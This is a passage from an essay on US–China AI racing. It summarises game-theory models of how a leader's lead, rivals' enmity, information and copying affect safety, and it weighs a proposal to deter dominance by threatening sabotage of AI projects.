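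A joint slowdown is still a long way off. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this reflects suspicion of American motives and could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Even then, each government would need a way to check that the other's developers were keeping to the agreement, and Leicht and Singer say the science of doing so is still at an early stage. American companies have begun to let outside evaluators in, but neither government is likely to accept evaluators from the other country at companies such as DeepSeek and OpenAI. The two sides would have to rely on evidence they could gather with less access, such as the number of chips in a data centre and the electricity it uses.

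## What theory says about rivalry and safety

Formal models only partly support the idea that a close rival forces a developer to cut corners, which people on both sides of the argument over safety rules often assume. These models work out what rational competitors would do under stated assumptions. In the best-known one, a shorter lead reduces safety. Close races turn out less badly in later models, and in some of them two equally matched developers are more careful than a leader and a follower.

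### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

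Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the other teams. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by Δ. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower's expected payoff is almost *s* − Δ from winning this way and *s*(1 − *e*) from letting the leader win. The follower therefore does better by undercutting whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can take precautions only up to that level without giving the follower a reason to undercut.

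With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. If it tried 0.7, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 from losing, so it would take the gamble. The chance of disaster changes with the lead and the enmity as follows:

| Lead | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 |
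|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 25% |

A policy that widens the gap makes this race safer, but enmity matters just as much. If chip controls lengthened the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 and the resentment they caused raised enmity from 0.8 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. The lead is measured in units of capability, and nobody knows how to convert six or seven months into those units.

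The number of teams and what they know about one another matter too. With μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.8, the formulas in the paper give these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 38% | 75% |
| Only its own | 63% | 80% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 79% |

The race is safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to skip precautions, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues also find that a higher μ always lowers the danger, because skill then counts for more than skipped precautions. Extra teams usually add danger, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Having more teams then makes it more likely that the winner is strong and took few risks.

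### Rivals that can slow down together

In that model the teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

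The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race regardless of what the other does, because at least one would do better by changing its behaviour. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

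Between the limits, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example with a risk of 0.9, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it keeps racing and 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then races again. The leader does better by racing if its rival will always race, but by waiting if the rival will also slow down once it catches up.

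Letting the gap close can therefore lead to a truce. The follower adds no danger while it catches up, because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. In the middle range of risk, a very wide gap is an obstacle to a truce, since the leader would have to give up profits during a long wait for the follower to catch up. A policy that widens the gap could make the truce harder to reach.

If the danger from racing is great enough and both sides share it, each wants to stop as long as the other does too, and the difficulty is trusting that the other will. People who favour racing often have in mind a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that picture and argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest.

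### The frustrated follower

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines when a gap between rivals is more dangerous than a tie. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology that would give a decisive advantage to the first to use it successfully. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can use the technology safely.

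If enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology is too weak to have much chance of winning, the follower waits. In that case, helping it catch up adds risk. If enmity is high and its technology is good enough to win, the follower gambles on a version it barely understands. Catching up would make it more careful, because it could get the same performance more safely.

A wider gap may therefore make a follower reckless if it is only somewhat behind, but a follower that is hopelessly behind gives up. Chinese developers have strong models and are a few months behind, so they look more like the follower that may become reckless. Whether enmity between the two governments is high enough to make them gamble is a matter of judgement, and Stafford and colleagues warn against manipulating the gap when reducing hostility might work better.

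They also find that safer technology can increase the overall danger. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions whenever each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above roughly 20%, both hold back while one is ahead. A safety improvement that lowered the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore lead them to deploy versions they had been right to hold back.

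*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the idea of the reckless follower. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe choices. But only the player who chose unsafe development bore the risk, as in the earlier race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when one side's mistake would ruin both.

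A leader can also offer help in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of winning are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

### What rivals know about each other

Better information about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. States may compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but they may cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. In their model, making capabilities public is usually safer than having each state know only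 its own, except when even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

Published tests such as CAISI's could therefore calm a race if they show a large gap, or intensify it if they show a small one. A policy that widens the gap makes a calmer race more likely, provided both sides can see the result, while letting the gap close makes a more intense one more likely.

Rivals can also enforce restraint more easily when they can see each other's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can change speed, a firm that secretly breaks a truce builds a lead before its rival can respond. The longer it can hide its progress, the harder the truce is to sustain, which is an argument for placing outside evaluators in AI companies.

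Faster detection does not always help, though, and a small improvement could be worse than none. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also models firms that can stop only once and fear that their rival will never stop. In an example with odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational, the two firms can agree to stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If news arrives somewhat faster, each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.6, because a rational rival will then soon follow.

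### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way to enforce restraint, through the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then led Scale AI, which sold data and services to AI developers and the US military. They argue that if one country came close to building AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than accept defeat. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

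The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in training. If that failed, a rival could openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb them. A government that expected this would have little reason to hurry, since it could not keep a decisive lead. The proposal includes building data centres away from cities and agreeing on clear signals, so that an attack on an AI project would not start a wider war. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project has also outlined how such threats might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

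Under this theory, a wider gap eventually becomes dangerous for the leader because it makes the rival more likely to attack. A narrower gap gives the rival less need to attack, but both sides might then be nearing the point at which the other would strike.

Critics doubt that a rival would notice a bid for dominance in time, because a breakthrough in methods could happen inside an ordinary-looking data centre and no single moment marks the start of such a bid. Supporters can reply that large training projects are hard to hide, that AI companies leak, and that a threat can deter even if detection is uncertain. This reply is more convincing for huge data centres than for a small team with a new algorithm.

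Another objection is that the threat may not be credible. Bombing a data centre in Virginia would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Supporters answer that covert sabotage is less provocative and can escalate in steps. But limited sabotage may delay the target by only a few weeks, and a developer can keep copies of its weights elsewhere. Nuclear deterrence relies on a promise to retaliate after an attack, whereas deterring AI development this way requires a country to strike first, on uncertain intelligence and perhaps repeatedly. Rented computing power adds a further complication, because an attack on chips that a Chinese company rents in Johor would be an attack on Malaysia.

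The threat might still make both governments more cautious. I doubt it is reliable enough to replace an agreement, and a false alarm could cause the conflict it was meant to prevent.

### How copying changes the incentives

If a follower can soon copy a leader's model, the leader gains less from hurrying, but it also has less time to spend on safety before it loses its lead.

Armstrong's original model has no copying, but its formula for the leader's safety, Δ/*e*, can be extended to cover both effects. Copying during the race reduces the lead, Δ. The prospect of copying the winner's AI afterwards reduces enmity, *e*, because losing would be less bad for the follower. In the example with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, halving only the lead reduces the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.25, halving only the enmity raises it to 1 (complete safety), and halving both leaves it at 0.5.

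Which of the two effects dominates depends on whether we assume that the advantage of arriving first lasts once others can copy the leader's AI. If the first very powerful AI could speed up work on its successors so much that nobody ever caught up, copying earlier models would only shorten the lead. If followers could copy that AI too and compete with its owner a few months later, arriving first would be worth much less.

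*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an extreme case of the second kind. In the model, three developers race through a dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. If every developer published its findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace without a rule, because nobody could get ahead and each would bear the full risk of its own research. The risk figures come from a scenario, not from measurements. Real copying is slower and less complete than the model assumes, so it would remove only part of the reason to race.

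The illicit routes differ in how they affect the race:

- **Distillation** mainly helps a follower keep up, not overtake, so it puts less pressure on the leader's safety than the follower's test scores suggest.
- **Smuggled or rented chips** let a follower make progress of its own. They shorten the lead without making the loser's position any better, so in Armstrong's model they put more pressure on safety.
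- **Stolen weights** could produce a tie overnight. Stafford and colleagues expect a tie to be safer than a gap when enmity is high, but only if the follower has also learned to manage the technology. A thief might get the capability without that knowledge.

Copying can also make leading developers more secretive. If a developer keeps its best models private to prevent distillation, rivals find it harder to see whether it is honouring a truce.

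### What the models cannot show

All these models assume a trade-off between safety and either speed or performance, and critics of the race argument dispute how large it is. *Racing to the Precipice* subtracts safety from capability. *Against racing to AGI* explicitly assumes that racing increases risk. If precautions barely slow a developer, μ is high and even a close rival does little harm. Some safety work may also improve the product, since customers want models that follow instructions. The models show what follows from a given trade-off, but measuring that trade-off would require evidence from inside the companies.

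The results also depend on how a model assumes developers create danger. In Gan's model, the danger comes mainly from speed, and forcing every developer to devote 25% of its compute to safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. Such a rule would look much more effective in a model where neglected precautions caused most of the danger.

Models of international races treat each country as one actor, but neither the United States nor China is one. In Armstrong's model with public information, the leader's level of caution depends on its lead over the second-ranked team, which would usually be another American developer. In that case, widening the gap with China would not affect the leader's caution.

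That conclusion assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of an American competitor with an enmity of 0.3, and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese one with an enmity of 0.8. The American competitor would limit the leader's safety to 0.67 and the Chinese one would limit it to 0.5, so the Chinese limit would be tighter. If chip controls extended the lead over China to 0.6, the American limit would become the tighter one. Extending that lead further would then add no safety unless a rule also bound American developers.
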